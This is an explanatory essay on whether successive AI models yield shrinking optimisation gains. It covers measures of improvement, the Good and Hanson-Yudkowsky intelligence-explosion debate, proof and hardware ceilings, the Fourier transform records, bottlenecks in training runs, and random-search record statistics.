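# Diminishing returns in AI-driven optimisation: do successive AI models find ever smaller improvements?

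## The argument and the terms it needs

Diminishing returns set in when each further unit of effort yields less than the one before it. In AI-driven optimisation, the term describes a pattern that some researchers expect, in which the first model good enough for a task finds large improvements and later, stronger models find ever smaller ones.

Suppose an engineer has a program that takes 100 seconds to run, and an AI model rewrites it to take 10. A year later, the engineer gives the 10-second version to a stronger model. How much faster that model can make it depends on the fastest possible program. If no program could do the job in under 9 seconds, the stronger model can gain very little. If a hundredth of a second is possible, it could still speed the program up a thousandfold.

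AI companies have a direct interest in the answer, because they use their models to speed up the software that trains the next ones. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It also runs a small test of how well each new model can speed up training software. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and is asked for the fastest version that still passes checks for correctness. *The Research Loop* relays the company's finding that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026.

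Both models started from the slow code, so the test does not directly show how much Mythos Preview could have sped up Opus 4's finished version. But a 52-fold speed-up is about 17 times as large as a threefold one, so a typical Opus 4 result left room for roughly a further 17-fold speed-up at least.

### Ceilings, headroom and ways to count a gain

The engineer's task is a *design problem*, a search for the best design under fixed rules, scored by a number such as speed, cost or error. Here the rules would fix the computer, the input and the output that the program must produce. The *ceiling* is the best score that any design could reach under those rules, whether proved or only estimated. For running times, where lower is better, the ceiling is the shortest possible time. *Headroom* is the gap between the best known design's score and the ceiling. If the engineer buys a faster chip, the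 rules change, and the task becomes a different design problem with a different ceiling. A *generation* is one release of AI models, followed by a stronger one.

In AI research, much of the debate concerns *algorithmic efficiency*, usually written *A*, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method halves the computing power needed, *A* doubles. The gains vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on any one piece of text, at about 2 times, or perhaps 3 in the highly optimised version by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It puts the combined gain from five other changes, including a new way to encode the positions of words and a better method of cutting text into pieces, at less than 1.5 times.

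How large a gain looks depends on the measure. Suppose the stronger model cuts the running time of the engineer's program from 10 seconds to 1, and the shortest possible time is half a second.

| | Run time | Seconds saved | Speed-up | Share of the original gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 100 s | – | – | – |
| After the first model | 10 s | 90 | 10 times | 90% |
| After the second model | 1 s | 9 | 10 times | 9% |

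The second model saved a tenth as many seconds as the first, but it cut the running time by the same ratio. The *share of gap closed* is the improvement divided by the distance from the starting design to a stated reference. The table uses the ceiling as the reference, but people seldom know the ceiling, so they often use the human record instead. The share also depends on the starting point. The second model closed 95% of the gap if it is measured from the 10-second program that the model actually received.

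Which measure to use depends on what the program is for. Someone who waits for a single result cares about the time saved, and will barely notice the second improvement. A laboratory that runs the program repeatedly cares about the ratio of running times. In 1,000 seconds it could run the original program 10 times, the first model's version 100 times and the second model's version 1,000 times, so the first improvement adds 90 runs and the second adds 900 more. Algorithmic efficiency behaves the same way, because it is the inverse of the resources a task requires.

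In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a similar distinction for growth in machine intelligence. Going from 1 unit to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4 on a relative measure, and the same as going from 2 to 3 on an absolute one. A lot of disagreement about whether AI progress is "slowing" comes from using different measures.

### The argument in premises

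With these terms the argument for ever smaller improvements runs as follows.

1. Every design problem has a ceiling.
2. The first AI system capable of serious work on a problem covers most of the distance to the ceiling.
3. Later systems have only the remainder to share.
4. So the gain from each generation shrinks.
5. AI research is a set of design problems.
6. So AI research slows down too, even as the AI systems that do it get stronger.

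The conclusion that gains shrink very nearly follows if they are measured in absolute units. Once the first model has saved 90 of the possible 99.5 seconds, no later model can save more than 9.5. The later gains need not shrink in order, though, since a second model might save 1 second and a third 7. The conclusion does not follow if gains are measured as ratios. Saving the last 9.5 seconds would be a twentyfold speed-up, which is larger than the first model's tenfold speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, where equal factors count as equal distances, the first model covered only 43% of the way from 100 seconds to half a second. So the claim that it covered "most of the distance" can be true in seconds but false as a ratio, which is the measure that matters to a laboratory.

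Even if returns diminish on every individual problem, they need not diminish across AI research as a whole unless the set of problems is fixed. Researchers who exhaust one problem can keep up their pace by moving to a new one.

Mathematical proofs and physical limits can establish how much improvement is possible. Experiments in which a stronger model starts from a weaker model's best design would help show whether the first capable system achieves most of that improvement. Anthropic's speed-up test is close to such an experiment. A stronger model may also find improvements that the weaker one could never have found.

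Long records of work on one fixed problem show how the cost of improvement changes as the room for it shrinks. The research organisation METR has studied one such record, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model in the least time. METR (2026) estimates that a further 1% improvement now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Diminishing returns in proportional terms would appear as a rise in the cost of each further 1% improvement, which a single estimate cannot show.

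The relevant evidence on the claim about AI research as a whole is how past research effort compares with its results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than research inputs, returns to research are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and AI systems that add to those inputs would accelerate progress.

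### Good's explosion and the reply to it

An older argument starts from the same fact, that AI systems can work on AI design, but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the passage relies on repetition: each AI system builds the next, and each is better than the last at building its successor.

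Repeated improvement does not by itself produce an explosion. Suppose the second machine is 100% better than the first, the third 50% better than the second, and the fourth 25% better than the third, with the percentage continuing to halve. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but none is ever five times as good as the first. Good's argument works only if the gains do not shrink like this, and in that passage he gave no reason why they would not.

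The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this point in blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI system's capability. Yudkowsky accepted that weak systems face diminishing returns. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can run, might make itself perhaps 50% faster by optimising its own code, and then never improve itself again. An early AI program called Eurisko improved some of its own rules of thumb, made a few more changes, and then stopped improving.

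He expected a different pattern from stronger systems. Once an AI's output feeds back into its own design, he argued, progress should "either flatline or FOOM", because only a very particular law of diminishing returns would produce steady growth at a pace humans could follow. He also thought evolution had shown that better minds do not get harder to find, at least up to the human level. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size.

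Hanson objected that one can always get growth to infinity on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In a real economy, he said, dozens of factors interact, and the result is usually plain exponential growth. Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has many visible flaws, so an AI could go well beyond it just by correcting them. Hanson replied that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy does not mean one knows how to make a car.

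Hanson had the stronger argument in that last exchange. Visible flaws are evidence that there is room for improvement, but little evidence of how much work the improvement would take. Evolution does provide evidence about the amount of work, but only for blind trial and error over millions of years, and Yudkowsky himself listed as a loophole the possibility that deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where evolution had not. Goetz, a commenter on the original posts, made the same objection more precisely, arguing that anyone who keeps learning about a single domain gets logarithmic returns and needs exponentially more resources to maintain a constant output. An AI that studied only how to improve itself would be in that position.

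Yudkowsky took up the logarithmic objection five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much better at thinking a system becomes when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He borrowed the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is even slightly above 1. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

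Yudkowsky stated the diminishing-returns case fairly, under the name "intelligence fizzle". If work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*), and the system adds that improvement to its next round of work, the next yield is log(*w* + log(*w*)). With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first yield is 6.91 and every later one stays below 6.92, so the feedback loop adds almost nothing. In reply, he again cited the record of evolution, and added that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. He presented the size of the return as an open problem. Good's argument needs the assumption that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, had named this assumption the "proportionality thesis".

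Thorstad thinks no one has justified that assumption. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and later catches take longer. In his view, most processes that generate ideas eventually slow down in this way, so those who expect growth to keep accelerating across many orders of magnitude bear the burden of proof.

By 2026 AI systems were doing real work on their successors, and the reply could draw on more practical experience. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) uses the title phrase for what he expects. He agrees that models will become central to AI development, but thinks friction will weaken the feedback, with more loss and repetition as companies add computing power and AI agents. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. This forecast is milder than it may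 sound, because linear progress still adds the same amount each time. A quantity that goes from 100 to 200 to 300 gains 100 at each step, while the percentage gain falls from 100% to 50%. In the engineer's program, by contrast, the ratios stayed equal while the savings shrank.

One of Lambert's reasons is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as a model's error on test text, but a lower error does not reliably give users a more productive model. The best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product, he estimates that over 90% of the challenge is in the last 1 to 3% of performance. That figure is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement.

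*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 that supports the same conclusion. Researchers gave AI models the research questions of unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the attempts. The models could build the experimental software, but they did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed. Results like these are evidence against an imminent explosion. They also weaken the diminishing-returns argument, because if AI research is more than a set of design problems, a slowdown on design problems does not necessarily mean a slowdown in AI research.

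The futurist Ramez Naam also expects sharp diminishing returns. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still predicts very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

An intelligence explosion is compatible with a ceiling on capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows that some upper limit would probably end any explosive phase. But if that limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a short period of explosive growth could still increase capability enormously before the limit began to slow it.

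## How much improvement a design problem allows

Past progress shows only the minimum improvement that a problem allows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between that model's release in 2019 and 2026. The methods of 2019 therefore left room for at least a 700-fold gain, but this figure doesn't show how much room remains. Working that out requires finding the limit itself, by a mathematical proof or from the limits of a machine. Where neither is available, people rely on belief, and some confident beliefs about such limits have been badly wrong.

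### Ceilings from proofs

A proof of this kind usually establishes a *lower bound*, an amount of work that no method can go below. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, mentions that about *n* log *n* steps is provably the best possible for sorting *n* items. Here log *n* is roughly the number of times *n* can be halved before it reaches 1, which is about 20 for a million items.

Five items can be arranged in 120 different orders. A program that sorts by comparing pairs gets one of two answers from each comparison, so with six comparisons it can distinguish at most 64 orders. It therefore needs at least seven comparisons to guarantee that it can sort five items. For 1,000 items, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 8,530. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 8,977, so later methods could reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by at most 5%.

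This bound applies only to programs that sort by comparing pairs of items. A program that groups numbers by their digits, as a post office sorts letters by postcode, makes no such comparisons and can finish in fewer steps.

Designers of error-correcting codes have come even closer to their theoretical limit. A code adds redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise, and a better code lets the transmitter use less energy per bit. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved what the minimum possible energy is. Engineers measure a code's distance from this *Shannon limit* in decibels, a logarithmic unit in which 10 decibels is a factor of 10 and 3 decibels is a factor of about 2.

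A code that sends two binary symbols for every bit of the message needs at least 0.19 decibels of energy per bit, relative to the noise. A transmitter with no code needs about 9.6 decibels to keep errors to one bit in 100,000, which is nearly nine times the minimum energy. The turbo codes that Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented in 1993 needed about 0.7 decibels, or 12% more energy than the minimum. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and three colleagues simulated a code that came within 0.04 decibels of the minimum, and calculated that very long codes of the same family could come within 0.0045 decibels.

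A gap of 0.04 decibels is less than 1% in energy, so no later designer, human or AI, can save more than that under the same rules. But the rules don't limit delay. The simulated code worked on blocks of ten million symbols, and a phone call at 10,000 bits per second would take more than eight minutes to fill one. Finding good codes for short blocks is a separate design problem with a stricter limit. If the transmitter may spread each bit over any number of symbols, the original limit drops to −1.59 decibels, about a third less energy.

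### Ceilings from hardware

Most AI models train on graphics processors, or GPUs. Each GPU has a maximum speed for arithmetic and another for moving data to and from its memory. Suppose a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations per second, which is close to the rating of Nvidia's H100, and a program that multiplies large matrices (grids of numbers) achieves 500 trillion. The program runs at 50% of peak, so no rewrite that does the same arithmetic on the same chip can more than double its speed. A program already at 90% of peak could gain at most 11%.

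Other programs hit the memory limit first. To add two long lists of numbers, the chip does one addition per pair but has to fetch two numbers and store a third. If each number takes two bytes and the memory can move 3 trillion bytes per second, the chip can finish at most 500 billion additions per second, or 0.05% of its arithmetic peak. A program running at that rate has no room to speed up, although a comparison with the arithmetic peak would suggest it could run 2,000 times faster.

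A chip's peak speed also depends on the type of operation. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group, points out that GPUs contain tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices, which work at 16 times the rate of the chip's general arithmetic. A program that has reached the peak for general arithmetic may therefore still be able to run up to 16 times faster, if someone can restate its task as matrix multiplication. Skipping scattered entries in a matrix can make a program slower, even though it saves arithmetic, because it prevents the program from using the tensor cores.

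### Ceilings that people only believed in

Murtagh (2026) reports in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that for millennia mathematicians believed the method taught in schools was the fastest way to multiply. In 1960 a 23-year-old student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster one. To multiply 47 by 63, the school method needs four small products: 4 × 6, 4 × 3, 7 × 6 and 7 × 3. Karatsuba's method needs three: 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 3 = 21 and (4 + 7) × (6 + 3) = 99. Subtracting 24 and 21 from 99 leaves 54, which is the sum of the other two products, 4 × 3 and 7 × 6. For numbers of 1,024 digits, repeating the method on smaller and smaller pieces reduces the number of small products from about a million to 59,049.

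People can also overestimate how much improvement is possible. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ steps by the school method. Researchers have been lowering that exponent since the late 1960s, and by the autumn of 2026 the record was 2.371. The exponent cannot go below 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that 2 was the true value. In October OpenAI published an algorithm with an exponent of 2.25, and on 24 November it proved that no algorithm can do better. The exponent could therefore fall from 2.371 by only about a third as much as those colleagues believed.

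### The Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform takes *n* samples of a signal, such as a sound, and works out how strongly each of *n* frequencies contributes to it. Computing it directly from its definition takes about *n*² steps, or a trillion for a million samples. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n* steps, or 20 million. Maier (2026) points out in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the fast Fourier transform runs in every MRI scanner, audio codec and mobile phone.

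For the next 61 years nobody improved on *n* log *n* by more than a constant factor. When *n* is a power of two, the lowest known count of arithmetic operations fell from 4*n* log *n* in 1968 to 3.75*n* log *n* in 2023, a saving of about 6% in 55 years.

Several proofs seemed to confirm this ceiling, but each applied only to a restricted class of programs. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof covers programs in which every step adds two earlier values, each multiplied by a constant no larger than 1. The proof uses the determinant, which measures how much a transformation stretches volume. Each step can at most double the largest determinant the program has built up so far. The Fourier transform has a determinant of size *n* to the power *n*/2, so a program needs at least (*n*/2) log *n* steps to reach it. If the constants may be larger than 1, a single step can raise the determinant by any amount,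 and the proof no longer works.

Nir Ailon later replaced the limit on constants with a limit on *R*, which measures roughly how much a program can magnify rounding errors. *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) gives a minimum proportional to (*n* log *n*)/*R*. A program could therefore beat *n* log *n* by a large factor only if it could also magnify rounding errors greatly. Neither proof ruled out a faster program that uses large constants and magnifies rounding errors.

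On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that its AI had found. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) picks out one of them, a Fourier transform that takes fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The number of steps is proportional to *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε), where ε is 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, that formula saves far less than one step out of 20 million. It would halve the number of steps only when log *n* reached 2 to the power of 10 trillion.

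vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) explains the closely related algorithm for multiplying whole numbers, which also relies on Fourier transforms. The algorithm breaks a long transform into shorter ones whose lengths are different prime numbers. It runs these side by side, so that their simplest steps happen at the same moment, and merges those steps into a larger operation called a Walsh transform. The AI had found a way to do huge batches of Walsh transforms slightly faster than anyone thought possible. The same article calls most such algorithms "galactic", because their constant factors are too large for them to pay off at any practical size.

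The mathematician David Harvey, who helped to find the *n* log *n* method for multiplying whole numbers, objected to jokes about the tiny exponent ε, which was only 2⁻¹⁸² in the first version of the multiplication result. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) calls the improvement enormous, because each advance since 1971 had removed a factor smaller than log log *n*, and any fixed positive power of log *n*, however small, eventually outgrows log log *n*. He is right about the theory, but his stronger point is that experts had widely believed *n* log *n* to be optimal, and a saving of any size proves them wrong.

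Once the barrier had been broken, others quickly increased the saving. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks these records, lists a Fourier saving of 0.00102 by 11 October, ten billion times the original. Progress then levelled off. In November, *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) raised the saving to 0.0030201659, which was 0.0000000059 more than the previous proof could support. Yao and Liu also calculated that their construction could not exceed about 0.003020165977, so they had closed about 99% of the gap between the previous proof and that limit.

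On 24 November OpenAI published a result with a saving of one half. The last column of the table shows the value that replaces log *n* in each formula for about a million samples, ignoring constant factors.

| Date | Saving in the exponent | Factor in place of log *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 October 2026 | 0.0000000000001 | 20.00 |
| 11 October 2026 | 0.00102 | 19.94 |
| November 2026 (Yao and Liu) | 0.00302 | 19.82 |
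| 24 November 2026 | 0.5 | 4.47 |

The last row measures work differently. Yao and Liu also count the work of preparing constants and looking up data, while the November result counts only the gates in a *linear circuit*. Each gate forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available, with any constants as weights. OpenAI proved that some circuit computes the transform with about *n* times the square root of log *n* gates, up to an arbitrarily small extra power of log *n*, and that no circuit can do it with fewer. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has confirmed both results.

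In Maier's account of the proof of the minimum, any circuit with too few gates would make it possible to write a certain matrix as the sum of two simple ones, one whose rows are all combinations of a few rows and one that is almost entirely zeros. Matrices derived from the Fourier transform cannot be split that way. The faster circuit starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only additions and subtractions. It processes many inputs together, computes nearly all of the results with a fairly simple polynomial, and corrects the few positions where the polynomial is known in advance to give the wrong result.

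The record stood for 61 years, and once it was broken, progress almost stopped within five weeks, but further improvement was possible both times. The first plateau reflected what people had thought of, and the second reflected the limit of one construction. In matrix multiplication, however, the 2.25 exponent turned out to be optimal. Big O Speedrun listed no improvement on that exponent in the days after its release, while rivals were beating OpenAI's Fourier and whole-number results. Without a proven lower bound, a stalled record does not show whether further improvement is possible.

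Once that proof matches the best design, later models can improve the design very little. A future AI may shrink the constant factor in the Fourier circuit or remove the small extra power of log *n*, but it will not find a linear circuit whose complexity grows like *n*(log *n*)^0.4, however intelligent it is.

Linear circuits do not settle how much faster real Fourier programs can run, because they ignore the time spent moving data and reading memory, which according to Maier dominates the running time. He puts the largest possible saving for a million samples at four to five times before constant factors, which the paper does not give explicitly. Engineers have gained more than that by fitting the computation to the chip. *FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) made better use of the tensor cores to speed up convolutions, which rely on Fourier transforms and which some AI models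 use to combine information across long sequences. The speedup was up to 7.93 times over PyTorch, a standard software library. Lower bounds on the number of gates cannot rule out gains of that kind, but the chip's arithmetic and memory rates eventually limit them.

### From one part to the whole

A model's training run consists of many operations, and an improvement to one of them counts only in proportion to its share of the total. Suppose a run uses computing power *T*₁ for one part of its work and *T*₂ for the rest, so that *T* = *T*₁ + *T*₂. The algorithmic efficiency of the run is then *A* = 1/*T*. Giving each part an efficiency of its own, *A*₁ = 1/*T*₁ and *A*₂ = 1/*T*₂, turns the sum into

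1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

If *A*₁ grows without limit, 1/*A*₁ shrinks to nothing and *A* approaches *A*₂. The neglected part sets a ceiling for the whole.

For example, suppose the first part takes 80 hours on a fixed set of chips and the second takes 20. An AI system then repeatedly doubles the efficiency of the first part without changing the second.

| Doublings of *A*₁ | First part | Whole run | Speed-up of the whole from the latest doubling |
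|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 h | 100 h | – |
| 1 | 40 h | 60 h | 1.67 times |
| 2 | 20 h | 40 h | 1.50 times |
| 3 | 10 h | 30 h | 1.33 times |
| 4 | 5 h | 25 h | 1.20 times |

Each doubling of the first part's speed is equally impressive, but it saves less time on the whole run than the previous one, and no number of doublings can make the run more than five times as fast. Returns can therefore diminish even when the part being improved is far from its own limit.

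The *elasticity* of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage change in the first that a 1% change in the second causes, with everything else held fixed. By the same relation, the elasticity of *A* with respect to *A*₁ equals the first part's share of the total cost, which starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.2 after four doublings.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel used to train Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, in this case matrix multiplication. A 23% speed-up shortens the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the kernel must have taken up roughly 5% of the training time. Even a successor that reduced the kernel's running time to zero could save only about 4% more. On a training run that costs $100 million, the original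 1% reduction would still save about $1 million.

Fu and colleagues improved a much larger part. They made convolutions run up to 7.93 times as fast and whole models up to 4.4 times as fast. If both maximum figures came from the same model, convolutions originally took about 88% of its running time.

Engineers can avoid the shrinking returns in the table by switching their effort to the second part. After two doublings both parts take 20 hours, and from then on a given percentage gain in the second part saves more time than the same gain in the first. If an AI system doubles the efficiency of both parts, the whole run becomes twice as fast, regardless of earlier gains. This requires a system that can improve the second part. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI will advance quickly at some kinds of optimisation and not at others, in which case rapid progress would be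 a growth spurt, an acceleration that stops once the part being improved is no longer the bottleneck.

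## Why a search yields less as it goes on

Improvements to a design can come more and more slowly even when much better designs are still possible. In the simplest case, the searcher never gets better at searching. It tries designs at random, each unrelated to the last, and keeps the best one so far.

### Random trials

As Krug shows in *Records in a changing world*, the *n*th trial has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new record, because all *n* trials come from the same source and each is equally likely to be the best. The tenth trial therefore has a 10% chance of setting a record, and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance. Counting the first trial as a record, a hundred trials produce about 5.2 records on average, and a million produce only 14.4.

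The proof holds for any continuous distribution of quality, so records come at the same pace whether or not the problem has a ceiling. Their timing is therefore no guide to how much room for improvement remains. Long stalls are normal in both cases. After any number of trials, the current record has a 10% chance of surviving until the searcher has made ten times as many. For example, a searcher that has worked at a constant pace for seven years has a 10% chance of going another 63 years without a new record.

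The size of the records does depend on the distribution. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, describes three classes.

In a bounded distribution, quality has a ceiling. Suppose each trial is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and a ceiling of 1. The *n* results divide that range into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length, so the expected gap between the best result and the ceiling is 1/(*n* + 1). Nine trials leave an expected gap of 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 99 trials. Each new record lands at random in the remaining gap and on average halves it, so improvements become smaller as well as rarer.

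If design quality follows an exponential distribution, it has no ceiling, but each extra point of quality makes a design rarer by the same factor. Each new record therefore beats the last by the same amount on average, but records become rarer as the search goes on. If the average trial scores 1, the expected best of *n* trials is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) used this formula for crop yields. Goetz, in an objection to Yudkowsky, described this pattern, in which steady progress requires exponentially growing effort.

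Outstanding designs are less rare in a heavy-tailed distribution. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of quality makes designs rarer by the same factor. If that factor is 8, the distribution has a *tail exponent* of 3, because 2³ = 8. Each record is then on average 50% better than the last, so the gains from one record to the next tend to grow.

| Trials | Bounded: expected gap to the ceiling | Exponential: expected best | Heavy-tailed (exponent 3): expected best |
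|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 2.83 | 2.85 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 5.18 | 6.27 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 7.48 | 13.5 |

Returns diminish in all three cases. Even with the heavy tail, ten times as many trials only slightly more than double the best result.

A searcher that makes ten times as many trials per day reaches each improvement in a tenth of the time, but it needs just as many trials to get there. In the bounded case, it reaches a gap of 0.1 sooner but still needs 90 more trials to reduce the gap to 0.01.

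Cheaper trials make it worthwhile to search for longer. Suppose one point of quality is worth the cost of 100 trials. In the exponential case, when the best result so far is *y*, one more trial adds an expected e^(−*y*) points. A searcher that looks only one trial ahead should therefore stop when *y* reaches 4.6. If trials become ten times cheaper, the stopping point rises by 2.3 points to 6.9, and another tenfold cut would raise it by the same amount.

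Records can keep coming at a steady rate if the number of trials grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, for instance, the chance of a record in a given year settles at one half. Krug recounts how Yang tested this idea on the Olympic Games. Yang estimated that the population supplying the athletes grew by about 8% between Games, which implies a new record in only about 7% of contests. Athletes broke Olympic records far more often than that, so more competitors could not be the whole explanation.

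### Kortum's model of research

Economists have used random trials to explain progress in industry. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) derives the learning curve of factories from random search in a fixed population of techniques. In this model, unit costs fall as a power of cumulative output, with irregular improvements, and eventually stop falling.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) applied the idea to a whole economy. In the paper's model, researchers draw new production techniques from probability distributions, and the best techniques found so far make up the technological frontier. As the frontier advances, fewer draws beat it.

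*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), which presents an earlier version of the model, describes the puzzle in American data that Kortum wanted to explain. Over three decades, the number of scientists and engineers in industrial research grew dramatically and productivity kept rising, but the number of domestic patent applications per year stayed roughly flat. In the model, an idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product, so the tenth idea succeeds with probability 1/10 and the hundredth with probability 1/100. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, the growth in research and the fall in the success rate eventually cancel out, and the number of patents per year becomes constant.

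For productivity to grow at a constant percentage rate as well, each patent must bring the same average percentage improvement. Kortum proved that only the Pareto distribution has this property. The growth rate of productivity then equals the growth rate of research divided by the tail exponent. If research grows by 4% a year and the exponent is 4, productivity grows by 1% a year.

If the number of researchers stops growing, productivity growth falls towards zero. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on the model, attributes this to researchers who keep searching the same distribution after the state of the art has advanced. The note argues that real researchers learn to look for more advanced techniques. Kortum's 1997 model allows for this by letting research improve the distribution itself.

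The 1994 model accounts better for why research gets harder than for how much it contributes to productivity growth. When Kortum set the model to match the growth of research and productivity, it overestimated the share of the workforce doing research. With settings that matched the actual share, industrial research accounted for only 10 to 20% of productivity growth.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) questioned whether good ideas follow a Pareto distribution. He also noted that patents and academic publications had increased substantially over time, which conflicts with a constant flow of new ideas. He instead modelled ideas as recipes that combine ingredients. Each added ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so ten ingredients allow 1,024 and twenty allow more than a million. If recipe quality is distributed exponentially, each doubling raises the expected quality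 of the best recipe by the same amount. The quality of the best recipe therefore grows exponentially if the number of ingredients does, even without the heavy tail of a Pareto distribution.

The result depends on researchers learning the quality of every recipe. Thirty ingredients can be combined into about a billion recipes, far more than anyone could test one at a time. Researchers could learn the quality of them all only if a few tests gave information about many recipes. That is impossible when each recipe's quality is an independent random draw, because testing one recipe then gives no information about the others.

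### When one trial informs the next

Researchers choose what to try rather than searching at random. Cunningham points out in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that random search has an absurd implication: a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

How much that choice helps depends on what Cunningham calls the landscape, in which each possible design is a location and its quality is the height of the ground there. He describes three types of landscape.

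- On a *random* landscape, the height at one location reveals nothing about any other. The searcher only has to remember where it has already looked, and further intelligence adds nothing to testing.
- On a *rugged* landscape, neighbouring locations have similar heights but distant ones are unrelated. A fairly simple extrapolation from the nearest results gives the best possible prediction.
- On a *regular* landscape, a deeper pattern connects distant locations. Every result can improve the predictions everywhere, so a more intelligent searcher can make much better use of the same data.

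Suppose an engineer faces 20 yes-or-no choices, which give 1,048,576 possible designs. If each choice adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others, the engineer can find the best design with 21 tests, by testing a starting design and the 20 designs that differ from it in one choice. On a random landscape, 21 tests would leave about 48,000 better designs undiscovered. Improving a design one choice at a time would not reliably lead to the best one either. Each design has 20 neighbours that differ from it in one choice, and it beats them all with probability 1/21, by the same reasoning as for records. The landscape therefore has about 50,000 designs that no single change can improve, and only one of them is the best.

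Most real problems lie between these extremes. Cunningham mentions the NK model from evolutionary biology, in which *N* is the number of choices and the effect of each depends on up to *K* others. At *K* = 0 the choices are independent, and as *K* rises the landscape becomes more random.

Sugarcane breeding in Barbados shows both diminishing returns and the value of choosing trials well. Evenson and Kislev describe a station there that grew seedlings from random crosses and kept the best. It released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it started a second programme, in which breeders chose the parents for particular traits.

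| Programme, 1929–39 | Seedlings tested per successful variety |
|---|---|
| Chosen crosses, first five varieties | 1,800 |
| Chosen crosses, next nine varieties | 2,700 |
| Random crosses | 13,000 |

In the new programme, the first five varieties took about 9,000 seedlings and the next nine about 24,300, so the number of seedlings needed per variety rose by half. If quality varied purely by chance and each new variety had to beat all the programme's earlier seedlings, those 24,300 would have produced only one or two varieties instead of nine. Breeders may have had an easier target, since a variety can sell well without being the best ever grown.

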